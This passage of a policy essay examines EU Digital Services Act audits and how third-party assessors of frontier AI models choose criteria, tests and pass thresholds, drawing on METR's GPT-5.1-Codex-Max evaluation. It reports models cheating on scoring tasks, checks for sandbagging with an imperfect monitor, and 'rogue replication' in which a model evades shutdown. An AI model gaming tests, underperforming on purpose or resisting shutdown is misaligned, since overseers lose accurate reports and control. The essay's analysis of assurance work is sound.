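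The final rules, which the Commission adopted in October 2023 and which are now Delegated Regulation 2024/436, start from the platform's criteria. Before the audit begins, the platform must give the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor defines the audit criteria "on the basis of" that information. Deloitte, which later audited four of the services, told clients that the Commission had removed any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria for management's. It noted that many audit providers and platforms had recommended the change.

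Auditors can still object to a benchmark, but only mildly. For each duty, they can conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If a platform complies according to its own benchmark but the auditor has remarks about that benchmark, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". Deloitte suggested that a platform and its chosen auditor could discuss what kind of remark this would be and when the auditor would make it. Such a discussion would be odd, because under the same rules platforms are not supposed to influence the auditor's conclusions.

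Other parts of the European Commission's rules require more of auditors. They can give even a "positive with comments" conclusion only if the platform complied with the legal obligation, which may be stricter than the benchmark. They must analyse whether the platform identified its risks appropriately and whether its countermeasures are reasonable, proportionate and effective. According to a recital on the duty to protect minors, auditors should understand what an appropriate measure would be for the particular service. They must reach these conclusions with reasonable assurance. The Commission told auditors to begin with the platform's benchmarks but did not explain what to do if a platform could meet its benchmark and still break the law.

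### What the first auditors did

The first reports, on 19 services, came out in late 2024. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reviewed most of them, using the accounting firm EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube as the main examples. In the Facebook report, EY copied the text of each legal duty into the space for audit criteria and added any definition used by Meta, Facebook's owner. EY's contract ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation", and its report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no case in which EY interpreted the law itself or called one of Meta's definitions inadequate.

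Meta's definitions therefore became the criteria. Complaints from users were handled in a "timely" way if they were dealt with within 72 hours. Users had posted illegal content "frequently" after seven infringements in a year, and the first penalty was a 24-hour block in the affected territory, which Holznagel found surprisingly lenient. Facebook had no definition of "undue delay" in dealing with trusted flaggers, the organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority.

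The 72-hour limit does well on some of the accountants' requirements. Two auditors with the same records would agree on whether Facebook had met it, and readers can understand it and find it in the report. The limit may be sensible, but Holznagel found no reason in the report for EY to treat 72 hours as timely and 96 hours as too slow.

Relying on the platform's definitions can also hide a problem. The DSA requires large platforms to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups had complained that this choice did not persist on Facebook and Instagram, but EY raised no concern. Holznagel attributes this to EY never having worked out whether the law required a lasting choice, which left it with no criterion for faulting a temporary one.

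Definitions also varied between platforms. *From Ambiguity to Accountability* (Chapman, 2025) compared how auditors and platforms handled the rules on recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos a user sees. Platforms must describe the "main parameters" of these systems in "plain and intelligible language" and let users change their settings through a "directly and easily accessible" option. Three of the platforms defined these terms as follows.

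| Platform | "Main parameters" | "Plain and intelligible language" | "Directly and easily accessible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | The criteria "most significant in determining" recommendations | No acronyms or complex technical terms | First shown in a pop-up; reachable with one click |
| Snapchat | The "primary factors determining output" | Straightforward words that are easy to understand | Available to all users |
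| TikTok | "Broad categories of signals" | Suitable for a general audience with varying technical skills | Redacted |

Pinterest's one-click rule is much more demanding than Snapchat's criterion, which a setting six menus deep could satisfy. YouTube and X left "main parameters" undefined. The public cannot tell what TikTok's auditor was checking because of TikTok's redaction, so that criterion is not "available" in the accountants' sense, at least to ordinary readers.

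### Skipped duties and disclaimers

Some auditors gave no conclusion on important duties that the Commission was investigating. EY gave none on 14 provisions for Facebook, including those on assessing and reducing risks to society, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. EY reasoned that the investigation might turn up significant contrary evidence, so it could not obtain enough evidence to form an opinion.

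The DSA contains no exception for duties under investigation. Holznagel also points out that EY did not cite confidentiality and reported full cooperation from Meta. An open investigation is a reason for an auditor to examine compliance more closely. Under the Commission's rules, outside signs of a problem can create "reasonable doubts", which oblige the auditor to carry out tests. Holznagel would count an investigation as such a sign, although the rules do not list investigations among their examples. EY could still have issued a disclaimer if its own tests had been inconclusive.

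The firms also limited what they said about algorithms. In its YouTube report, EY declined to give any assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", explaining that algorithms may not work consistently as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording for TikTok and LinkedIn. Holznagel calls this a white flag, since a suspicion that an algorithm doesn't work as intended is a reason to test it. EY did, however, check some of YouTube's code and documentation.

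FTI Consulting, which audited X, did more of what Holznagel wanted. It audited X's risk assessments even though the Commission had opened proceedings over them, and reported that it had seen no evidence of a "robust and effective" process. To decide whether X's terms and conditions were clear, it ran readability tests and disclosed the benchmark it used. Readers can work out some of FTI's criteria from its explanations, though FTI did not set them out systematically.

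FTI's audit also had serious weaknesses. The DSA requires platforms to send the Commission's public database a statement of reasons for each decision to restrict content. FTI found X compliant, even though X's own transparency report listed 19,828 automated actions and X had reported no use of automation in the database. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes this discrepancy and also notes that FTI found X gave outside researchers the access to public data that the law requires, although the Commission had issued preliminary charges accusing X of failing to do so. Chapman adds that FTI skipped planned tests of X's recommender systems because it lacked the resources. FTI was more willing than EY to interpret the law, but it still missed things that more testing might have caught.

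### What the verdicts had in common

Zornetta examined the public versions of all 19 reports, recording the auditors' conclusions on each obligation and looking more closely at the transparency duties, such as publishing figures on content moderation. Every auditor except those of X and Wikipedia used ISAE 3000. Only Wikipedia had a clean result, on all 77 of its applicable duties. Booking.com complied with 33 of 80.

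Adding up her counts by audit firm shows a pattern that the individual results hide.

| Auditor | Services | Compliant | Partly compliant | Not compliant | No verdict because of an investigation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 10 | 583 | 33 | 4 | 28 | 0 |
| Deloitte | 4 | 169 | 22 | 22 | 0 | 55 |
| KPMG | 3 | 162 | 38 | 4 | 25 | 0 |
| FTI Consulting | 1 | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
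| Holistic AI | 1 | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deloitte accounts for 55 of the 57 inconclusive results. EY audited more than twice as many services and had none. Deloitte's clients may have kept worse records. LinkedIn, for example, had no documented list of the steps and systems behind its transparency reports. Deloitte may also have been more willing to admit that it could not reach a conclusion. No service had two auditors, so the figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

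Zornetta credits EY with nine audits but lists ten services for it. One of her tables shows Zalando as non-compliant with a reporting duty, while another counts no non-compliant results for Zalando. "Partly compliant" is also not one of the three conclusions in the Commission's rules. Because of these problems, small differences in the table mean little, but the contrast between EY and Deloitte remains.

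Her study also contains the best evidence for using a company's own criteria, which in two cases were strict enough to expose a failure. YouTube's benchmark was to send statements of reasons to the database within four days, and EY found that 14% of them missed it. Deloitte applied Zalando's counting methods to Zalando's data and got different numbers from those the company had published.

The second study, *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), examined fewer reports more closely. It covered the audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages in all, and focused on three sets of duties that depend on algorithms: giving users control over recommendations, not showing minors advertising based on profiling, and not targeting advertising with sensitive personal data. Two researchers read every report and recorded, for each duty on each platform, how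 the auditor had checked compliance, what evidence it cited, how it defined ambiguous terms and what it concluded. They had only the public reports, so they could not tell whether confidential annexes described better tests.

Auditors used different methods for the same duty. To check users' control over recommendations, EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after a change of settings. For Facebook and Instagram, it checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach. KPMG acknowledged that it could not determine whether TikTok's settings had worked properly throughout the audit period.

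The advertising ban for minors applies when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is under 18. For Meta, this meant the age the user had stated, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. For YouTube, EY reported validating "with reasonable accuracy" that the platform sorted minors from adults using various data sources, but gave no accuracy figure. To check the ban on targeting with sensitive data, one auditor relied on a list of permitted targeting options, another on advertisers' contracts and the third on a filter for forbidden keywords. (EY did the first two.)

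Solarova and colleagues conclude that verdicts may reflect the auditor's choice of measure more than differences between platforms. The evidence supports only this tentative conclusion, because nobody applied two of the measures to the same platform to see whether the verdict changed. The study also suggests that auditors who admitted limits gave negative conclusions while those who made unsupported claims gave positive ones. This is less convincing because it depends on one platform, TikTok, for which Zornetta's table shows no non-compliant results.

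As a remedy, the researchers propose testing platforms with simulated users. In one example, automated accounts posing as 14- to 17-year-olds and as 18- to 25-year-olds would use a platform for up to an hour a day over 20 days. If the younger accounts did not see significantly fewer ads matching their interests than the older accounts, the researchers would conclude that the platform was profiling minors.

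This would produce far better evidence than a screenshot of a settings page, but it would not settle what the law means. A gaming advertisement might appear because of the video beside it, without any profile of the viewer, and whether that counts as profiling is a legal question. A small test could also miss a real difference between the age groups. The researchers accept that simulated users do not fully solve the problem of choosing a measure.

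All four analyses of the reports cover only the first round of audits, so they cannot show whether the firms have since changed their approach. In 2025, after that round, the Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors, which gave auditors an official source on one of the vaguest duties. Under the audit rules, auditors must also check in each new audit whether the platform met its auditing obligations the year before. A second auditor could therefore criticise gaps in the first audit. In many cases, though, the second auditor may be the same firm reviewing its own work, and it must then explain how it stayed objective.

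### Whether auditors have to interpret the law

Holznagel argues that the DSA requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA itself, and that an auditor who adopts the platform's definition of a duty is assessing compliance with that definition instead. Holznagel accepts that auditors would then disagree with one another, as lower courts do, and thinks these disagreements would help regulators, companies and others work towards a consensus.

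The other side made its case mostly in 2023, before any reports existed. CCIA Europe feared that differing legal interpretations would make the reports inconsistent. Verfassungsblog's article objects on constitutional grounds that auditors who decide what vague duties mean are acting as regulators, and that platforms choose and pay them. The accounting profession can also cite ICAEW's advice that management should explain how it has applied a vague law.

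These are good reasons for auditors to be cautious, but they do not show that auditors can avoid interpretation. If Facebook had defined "timely" as 72 days, EY could hardly have signed a positive conclusion. To accept 72 hours and reject 72 days, an auditor needs some idea of what "timely" can mean, even if it doesn't write that down. Deloitte did write down its interpretation when it audited Zalando, concluding that sending some statements of reasons to the database several weeks late could not count as "without undue delay".

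ISAE 3000 requires the assessor to determine whether the criteria are suitable. To judge whether a definition is relevant and complete, the assessor must consider the purpose of the legal duty. A firm that follows the standard therefore cannot leave the decision about suitability to its client.

Stating in a report the interpretation on which a conclusion depends is different from advising a company how to comply, which weakens the objection about legal advice. An accounting firm that lacks the legal knowledge can hire someone who has it. The European Commission's rules let auditors subcontract expertise, and the IAASB's standard has a procedure for relying on an outside expert.

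Holznagel's position also has problems. The Commission's rules tell auditors to base their criteria on the platform's benchmarks. Holznagel argues that this can only mean using compatible metrics, not adopting the platform's interpretation of its duties. But Facebook's 72-hour figure is both a metric and an interpretation of "timely", so the distinction doesn't help with the cases that matter. Another problem is that disagreement between auditors is useful only if someone with authority eventually resolves it. Until then, a platform can hire the firm whose interpretation suits it best.

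The auditors are right to worry about consistency, but adopting each platform's definitions doesn't make reports consistent either, as Pinterest and Snapchat show. Common criteria from a regulator or a standards body would make them consistent, which is why Mazars's proposal was the best the Commission received. Zornetta likewise recommends developing standard criteria with a wide range of participants.

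Until such criteria exist, the most defensible course lies between EY's and Holznagel's. The auditor starts with the company's definition and, if it is a reasonable interpretation of the duty, uses it and explains why. Otherwise, the auditor refuses a positive conclusion, even if the company has met its own definition. This fits the Commission's rules, which allow a positive conclusion only if the company complies with the obligation itself. It also limits the auditor's power, since the auditor rejects only unreasonable definitions and does not impose the one it prefers.

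### Choosing criteria for an AI developer

This approach works less well for AI developers than for platforms. Most people have some sense of how long a timely reply to a complaint can take, but far fewer know how many attempts a state-of-the-art hacking test needs, and experts may disagree. The range of reasonable answers could be wide enough to include almost any developer's definition. The assessor's check would then add little, and a favourable conclusion would mean mainly that the developer had followed its own policy, which the assessor's report should state plainly.

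An assessor can still look for criteria in a sensible order, starting with a binding official definition. If there is none, the next choice is a recognised standard or official guidance that is specific enough to pass the accountants' test. After that comes the developer's own definition, if it is a reasonable interpretation and the developer has given reasons for it. The assessor's own criteria come last because they have the least public authority, and the assessor should label them as its own in the report. If none of these is suitable, the assessor should refuse the job or disclaim a conclusion.

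If a developer has promised more than the law requires, an assessor also needs to check whether it has kept those promises. An auditor in Illinois, for example, must hold a developer to the stricter threshold in the developer's own framework even if a recognised standard would accept a looser one.

The assessor has to settle whose criteria to apply before signing the contract. EY had agreed in advance not to give legal interpretations, so resolving a dispute over the meaning of "timely" was outside its job. An Illinois auditor that signed a similar clause would still have to report whether the developer had "substantially complied", but it would have to rely on the developer's own interpretation.

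## Turning criteria into model tests and a verdict

An assessor who has settled whose criteria to apply still has to turn them into tests a model can pass or fail. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". Nobody can test that directly, since it would mean, for example, letting a model attack a real power grid. The assessor instead has to make choices that the law leaves almost entirely open: which route to the harm to test, which safe tasks resemble it, how hard to try to get the model to succeed, and what score should cause alarm.

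Suppose a firm agrees to assess whether a new model could cause a catastrophe by hacking. It decides that a model would be dangerous if it solved 20% of the firm's hacking tasks, tests the new model on 100 of them, and finds that it solves 18. The model appears to pass, but the firm could have failed it by making other choices that are just as easy to defend.

METR faced the same choices when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from OpenAI. In November 2025, it published a detailed account of the assessment and gave reasons for most of its decisions.

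### Choosing the harm and the tasks

SB 53 sets the same minimum for casualties and damage as the Illinois Act but defines the harm a little more narrowly. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

Testing for all of that would take several specialist teams, so the invented firm picks one scenario. In it, a criminal tells the model to spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and the model breaks into one company after another without further help. The firm builds 100 simulated company networks and asks the model to retrieve a marked file from each.

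METR chose two dangers to test for. One was a model that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other was "rogue replication", in which a model acquires money and computers, keeps itself running and evades attempts to shut it down. METR sees these as precursors to an AI takeover, so it considers a takeover unlikely if models are far from both. Its finding of low risk did not cover misuse, including help with biological weapons, because it did not test for that. Yet OpenAI was treating the same model as "High" capability in biology, one of OpenAI's own risk levels, and had released it with the matching safeguards.

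The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most consequential ways AI causes harm. One reason, according to Brundage and colleagues, is that auditors easily drift towards whatever gives the clearest results. Hacking exercises give clear results because the model either retrieves the file or it doesn't. It is much harder to write a task that shows whether a model would help someone gradually take over an institution.

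Even a well-chosen scenario needs stand-in tasks, which can overstate or understate what the model can do. The fictional company's networks have no security staff watching for intruders, so they are easier to break into than real ones. But the model works alone in the test, while a real criminal could step in whenever it got stuck. The assessor should state which error it thinks is larger.

METR used 170 software tasks, ranging from short coding steps to day-long research problems. It argued that scores on these tasks overstate the danger, because AI agents had generally done better on such tasks than in messier settings. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treated its scores as a rough upper limit on real-world ability. That was reasonable for the agents of 2025, but it depends on the gap persisting,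 so an assessor would have to check the gap again for each generation of models.

### How hard to push the model

Elicitation is the effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's full ability. Testers must decide whether to leave the safeguards on. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, describes a process in which companies first assess what a model can do and then assess their protections against it. SB 53's phrase concerns capabilities, which favours testing with the safeguards off. With them on, a model that can hack but refuses would look like one that can't, until somebody found a way around the refusal.

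The tester also chooses the model's tools and computing budget. METR allowed up to 32 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, for each attempt. This was its largest budget to date, but the model improved only modestly after the first 5 million. METR also compared scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. The model could handle tasks of about 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's scaffold, but less than an hour with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. METR could not run both on exactly the same tasks, but the gap is wide enough to show that a tester who uses the product as sold could badly underestimate a model.

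Some abilities may stay hidden whatever the budget. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that testers who can only send a model inputs and read its outputs will miss things. Testers with full access can also retrain the model slightly to search for dormant abilities, or examine its internal workings. METR had some extra access, including to the model's written reasoning, but it also relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it did not verify, that the company had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

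A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR checked 81 records of the model's reasoning for signs of this, both directly and with an automated monitor, and found none. The monitor had earlier caught 79% of artificial examples, so it could have missed real ones, and METR described its evidence on sandbagging as weak.

Models sometimes cheat, too. METR's monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and staff judged that the model had cheated in 14. Counting those 14 as failures cut the model's measured ability from tasks of about 3 hours 48 minutes to about 2 hours 45 minutes. That rule was sound for programming, because a model that tricks the scoring software hasn't written the program. In the invented hacking test, it might be better to count cheating as a success. A model that got the file by breaking into the firm's own scoring server would have failed the exercise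 as designed, but it would also have shown strong hacking ability.

### People as the yardstick

Readers can learn little from a score of 18% until they know how hard the tasks were. Assessors usually describe difficulty by comparison with people. Suppose a skilled human tester needs about eight hours to break into each of the invented firm's networks.

METR builds the comparison into its main measure, the time horizon. It pays people to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, this was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. At 80% reliability, it was about 30 minutes. An assessor who thinks a dangerous agent has to be dependable would use the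 shorter figure, while one who thinks an attacker can tolerate failures would use the longer one.

It also matters whose times are counted. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and leaves out those who gave up or failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous November post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the horizons with failed attempts included. This made the tasks look harder and raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's usual method may therefore understate models' capabilities, which is the more dangerous error for a safety test.

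ErnestScribbler also estimated what would happen if the people METR tested were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another. Horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model measured at eight hours might have a true horizon anywhere from three and a half hours to more than eighteen. But the time that horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether one model has crossed a fixed line, such as a legal threshold.

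Human time is also an imperfect guide to how difficult a task is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the systems hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take thirty. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, METR's assumption of a steady relationship between human time and difficulty held up fairly well, so the problem is less serious for thresholds measured in hours.

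### Eighteen tasks out of a hundred

The invented firm set its capability threshold at 20%. It reasoned that a criminal can attack many companies, so a model that gets into one in five could do enormous damage. Someone else could argue for 5% or 50%, and no experiment would show who was right, because the choice depends on how much risk people should have to accept.

The firm must also decide how to allow for chance. If it had built a different hundred networks of the same kind, the model might have solved 14 or 23 of them. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for percentages, gives a range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of tasks and *z* as 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

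(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 18 out of 100, the interval runs from 11.7% to 26.7%. The model passes if the firm just compares 18% with 20%, but fails if the firm requires the upper end of the interval to be below 20%. A more lenient firm might fail a model only if the whole interval lies above 20%. The table shows how many tasks a model could solve and still pass under each rule.

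| Rule for passing | Out of 100 tasks | Out of 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the interval is below 20% | 12 or fewer | Impossible, even with none solved |
| Observed score is below 20% | 19 or fewer | 1 or none |
| Lower end of the interval is not above 20% | 27 or fewer | 4 or fewer |

The lenient rule makes small tests easier to pass. With only ten tasks, a model could solve 40%, twice the threshold, and still pass. A developer who paid for the test would therefore have an incentive to keep it short. The strict rule has the opposite effect, since a developer with a fairly safe model needs a large test to prove it is safe. The strict rule also suits a duty to find out whether a model "could" pose a risk, although a developer could fairly reply that the word describes the model and doesn't specify how to treat confidence intervals.

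But a strict rule requires many more tasks when a model is close to the threshold. If the model still solved 18%, the firm would need about 1,540 tasks to bring the upper end below 20%. A cruder formula, which calculates the margin of error from the observed 18% instead of the 20% threshold, gives about 1,420, so the report should name its formula. Building 1,540 realistic networks could cost more than the rest of the assessment. The firm could instead report that the result was inconclusive because its test was too small to tell 18% from 20%.

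The interval covers only the chance error from which tasks the firm happened to write. Adding tasks would not correct for weak tools, unrealistic networks or a model that deliberately underperformed.

It also assumes one attempt at each task. If the model has an 18% chance of solving every task and each attempt is independent, the chance that ten attempts at a task all fail is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%, so its success rate within ten attempts rises to about 86%. On the same assumptions, a model that solved 3% of tasks on the first try would solve 26% within ten, and would also cross the threshold.

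Real tasks vary in difficulty. At the other extreme, the model might always solve the same 18 networks and never solve the other 82, so ten attempts would leave its score at 18%. The firm can measure the actual score by running the attempts. Whether they should count depends on the attack scenario it chose at the start. A ransomware gang can often try again with little to lose, but a failed break-in at a well-defended bank may alert the security team. If the firm counts ten attempts, it should reconsider the 20% threshold, which it chose with single attempts in mind.

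### The verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR used a version of the strict rule. It wanted to know whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous within six months, because a company can use a powerful model internally before releasing it. It resampled its own data to get a range of plausible values for the model's current horizon and for the speed of improvement. It also allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the resulting projections, the upper end of a 95% interval, was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Since other reasonable methods gave different answers, METR rounded its ceiling up to 20 hours.

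METR then judged that a model with a 20-hour horizon would still not be dangerous enough. A person working with AI can go ten times faster only by spending less than a tenth of the usual time on each job. Checking AI-written code in detail often takes longer than that, so the AI would have to be reliable enough to work almost unchecked. METR expected models at its ceiling to fall far short of that standard, failing more than a fifth of day-long tasks. It expected rogue replication to be harder still, because a model would have to keep outwitting police and fraud investigators.

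This is a good argument, and METR explained its steps clearly enough for others to challenge them. It is weakest at the top of the scale. METR judged a 20-hour horizon to be safe but never said what horizon would be dangerous, so readers cannot tell how large the margin was. Its tasks also might not have shown that a model had reached a dangerous horizon. When METR combined the best result any model had achieved on each task, the resulting hypothetical model had a horizon of only about ten hours, or about fifteen and a half without the tasks that seemed broken.

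### Why capable models are harder to measure

Models reached those limits quickly. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) described METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the model could do nearly everything in the test, so few very long tasks remained to separate good models from better ones. METR had also often guessed how long those tasks would take people instead of measuring it. An assessor could not have ruled out a horizon of 60 hours under the strict rule, or even six hours under the lenient one.

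METR responded by building harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, an assessment that took three and a half months to write would appear when the leading models had about twice the horizon of the ones it described. The 27-hour result shows that a judgement about 20 hours no longer helps much, though it does not show that models passed the old ceiling on the old scale, because the new tasks differ from those of 2025.

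Longer tasks solve only part of the problem, because much important work has no answer key. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's attempts to test judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

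These tests are closer to the skills that automated research would need, but their results depend partly on the assessor's own taste. Other researchers might have found some of the evaluations useful. A firm applying a 20% threshold to such work would need several graders, a rule for settling their disagreements and some evidence that their scores meant anything outside the firm.

As assessors run out of public tests, they turn to evidence from inside the companies, such as staff surveys and records of how engineers use the models. Three METR reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how this evidence changes the verdict.

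In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. The criterion was whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion, and METR found that it did not. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey whose answer options were too coarse, and had counted one missing response as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested this and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research. A single pass or fail verdict could not have shown both that the argument was flawed and that METR agreed with its conclusion.

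METR was less comfortable by November, when it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic set for itself. Like the example score of 18 out of 100, this result was too close to the line for anyone to be sure. "Plausible" was probably the right word, but a law that depends only on whether a developer identified a dangerous capability gives no guidance on what should follow from that judgment.

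METR had extensive access to confidential material for that work. In a companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Without that evidence, outsiders cannot redo METR's judgement the way they can recalculate the interval for 18 out of 100.

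*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) used the least evidence of the three reviews. The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal report alone and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The three reviews deserve quite different amounts of trust, even though they came from the same organisation and concerned the same company within six months.

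### Thirty-eight commitments out of forty

Compliance audits raise a similar problem, because auditors have to decide how large or serious a shortfall must be to change their conclusion. This threshold is called materiality. Under ISAE 3000, the accountants' assurance standard, a shortfall is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence decisions readers make based on the report.

METR applied much the same idea to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without using the word. It reran its analysis, counting cheating as success and removing seven faulty tasks. The horizon nearly doubled, to about 5 hours 15 minutes, but METR still considered that far from concerning, so the disputed choices were immaterial to its verdict. In the invented hacking test, where the score is 18% and the threshold is 20%, changing the result on two tasks would be material.

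Suppose an Illinois auditor must report whether a developer "substantially complied". The developer's safety framework contains 40 commitments, and the auditor finds that the developer kept 38. It published one policy update six days late and released a model before completing the risk review that the framework required.

Counting gives 95%. If the auditor had set the pass mark at 90%, the developer would pass. A count is predictable, two auditors will usually agree on it, and a developer cannot talk the auditor out of it. But it gives a late web page the same weight as a missing safety review.

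The count also depends on how the developer drafted its framework. If it had split the review into five commitments (to test for cyber risk, test for biological risk, write up the results, convene a committee and obtain a signature), the framework would have 44 commitments, and the same lapse would break five of them. With the late update, the developer would have kept 38 of 44, or 86%, and would fail the 90% rule for the same conduct. Developers therefore have an incentive to combine the commitments that are hardest to keep and split up the easy ones.

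An assessor could instead ask what each failure put at risk. The pre-release review was the company's chance to find a dangerous capability while it could still hold the model back. Most of the other commitments, such as keeping records and naming responsible staff, exist to support that decision. Someone relying on the audit, such as a hospital choosing a model or an official deciding whether to investigate, would want to know that the company had skipped the review, but almost no one would care about the six-day delay.

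If the developer finished the review three weeks later and found nothing wrong, that should affect how urgently it must act now, but not whether it complied, because it promised to know the answer before release and failed to. If a harmless outcome excused the lapse, auditors would find violations only after accidents.

If the verdict depends on how serious a failure is, auditors will disagree and a paying client can press for the milder view. The auditor can limit this by listing, before opening the records, the commitments it will treat as material on their own. Bogen similarly recommends defining in advance what test result would be worrying. The auditor should also decide how minor failures add up, because ten late updates might show that nobody was managing the framework, even though one is trivial.

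In Illinois, the law is also better read as judging deviations by their seriousness rather than their number, because the report must describe "material deviations" and a count can't identify which ones are material. The auditor should report the missed review as a material deviation. Whether the developer still substantially complied is arguable, but the stronger argument is that it did not if the review was the framework's main protection against releasing a dangerous model. The report can also include the count of 38 out of 40, so that readers who disagree have the facts.

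### How much the auditor takes on trust

All of this assumes that the auditor knows what happened. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to describe how well the auditor knows this. The table gives the levels' main features and the paper's January 2026 estimates of their cost and feasibility.

| Level | Time and access | What it can miss | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
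| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, training and test logs, interviews across the company | Problems in areas it did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
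| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

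Auditors can report different things at each level. At level 1, an auditor might report that during a three-week evaluation it found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, it could report that it had reproduced the company's internal tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure.

The value of an Illinois audit depends on that difference, because a level 1 audit cannot detect gaps between what the documents describe and what staff did. In the example of the 40 commitments, a level 1 auditor might find a completed review in the files without learning that staff finished it after the release. An audit of "substantial compliance" therefore needs something close to level 2. The Act does not require this, and the lowest estimate of what such an audit would cost equals the maximum penalty for a first violation.

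Higher levels also guard against what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor's finding is true of what it examined but not of the company. The invented firm could test the public model carefully while the company's employees used a more capable one with fewer restrictions. It could test the right model a week before engineers gave the model a new tool. It could find each component safe on its own when the combination was unsafe. Or it could approve the public service while thieves copied the model from a poorly protected research server and ran it without any safeguards.

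Assessors have begun to look beyond single public models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting employee-like access, which could support work at level 2 or above.

Most published work is still at the bottom of the scale. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first level 1 audits. METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting on their own was very low but not negligible. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation also fits level 1, since METR had about two weeks of access and assumed that a list of company assurances was true. The October 2026 review of Anthropic's misalignment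 section arguably falls below level 1, because the reviewers tested no models for it.

More access will not help if the company has made no claim precise enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims about it that an auditor could confirm or refute.

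### What evaluators' shared standards settle

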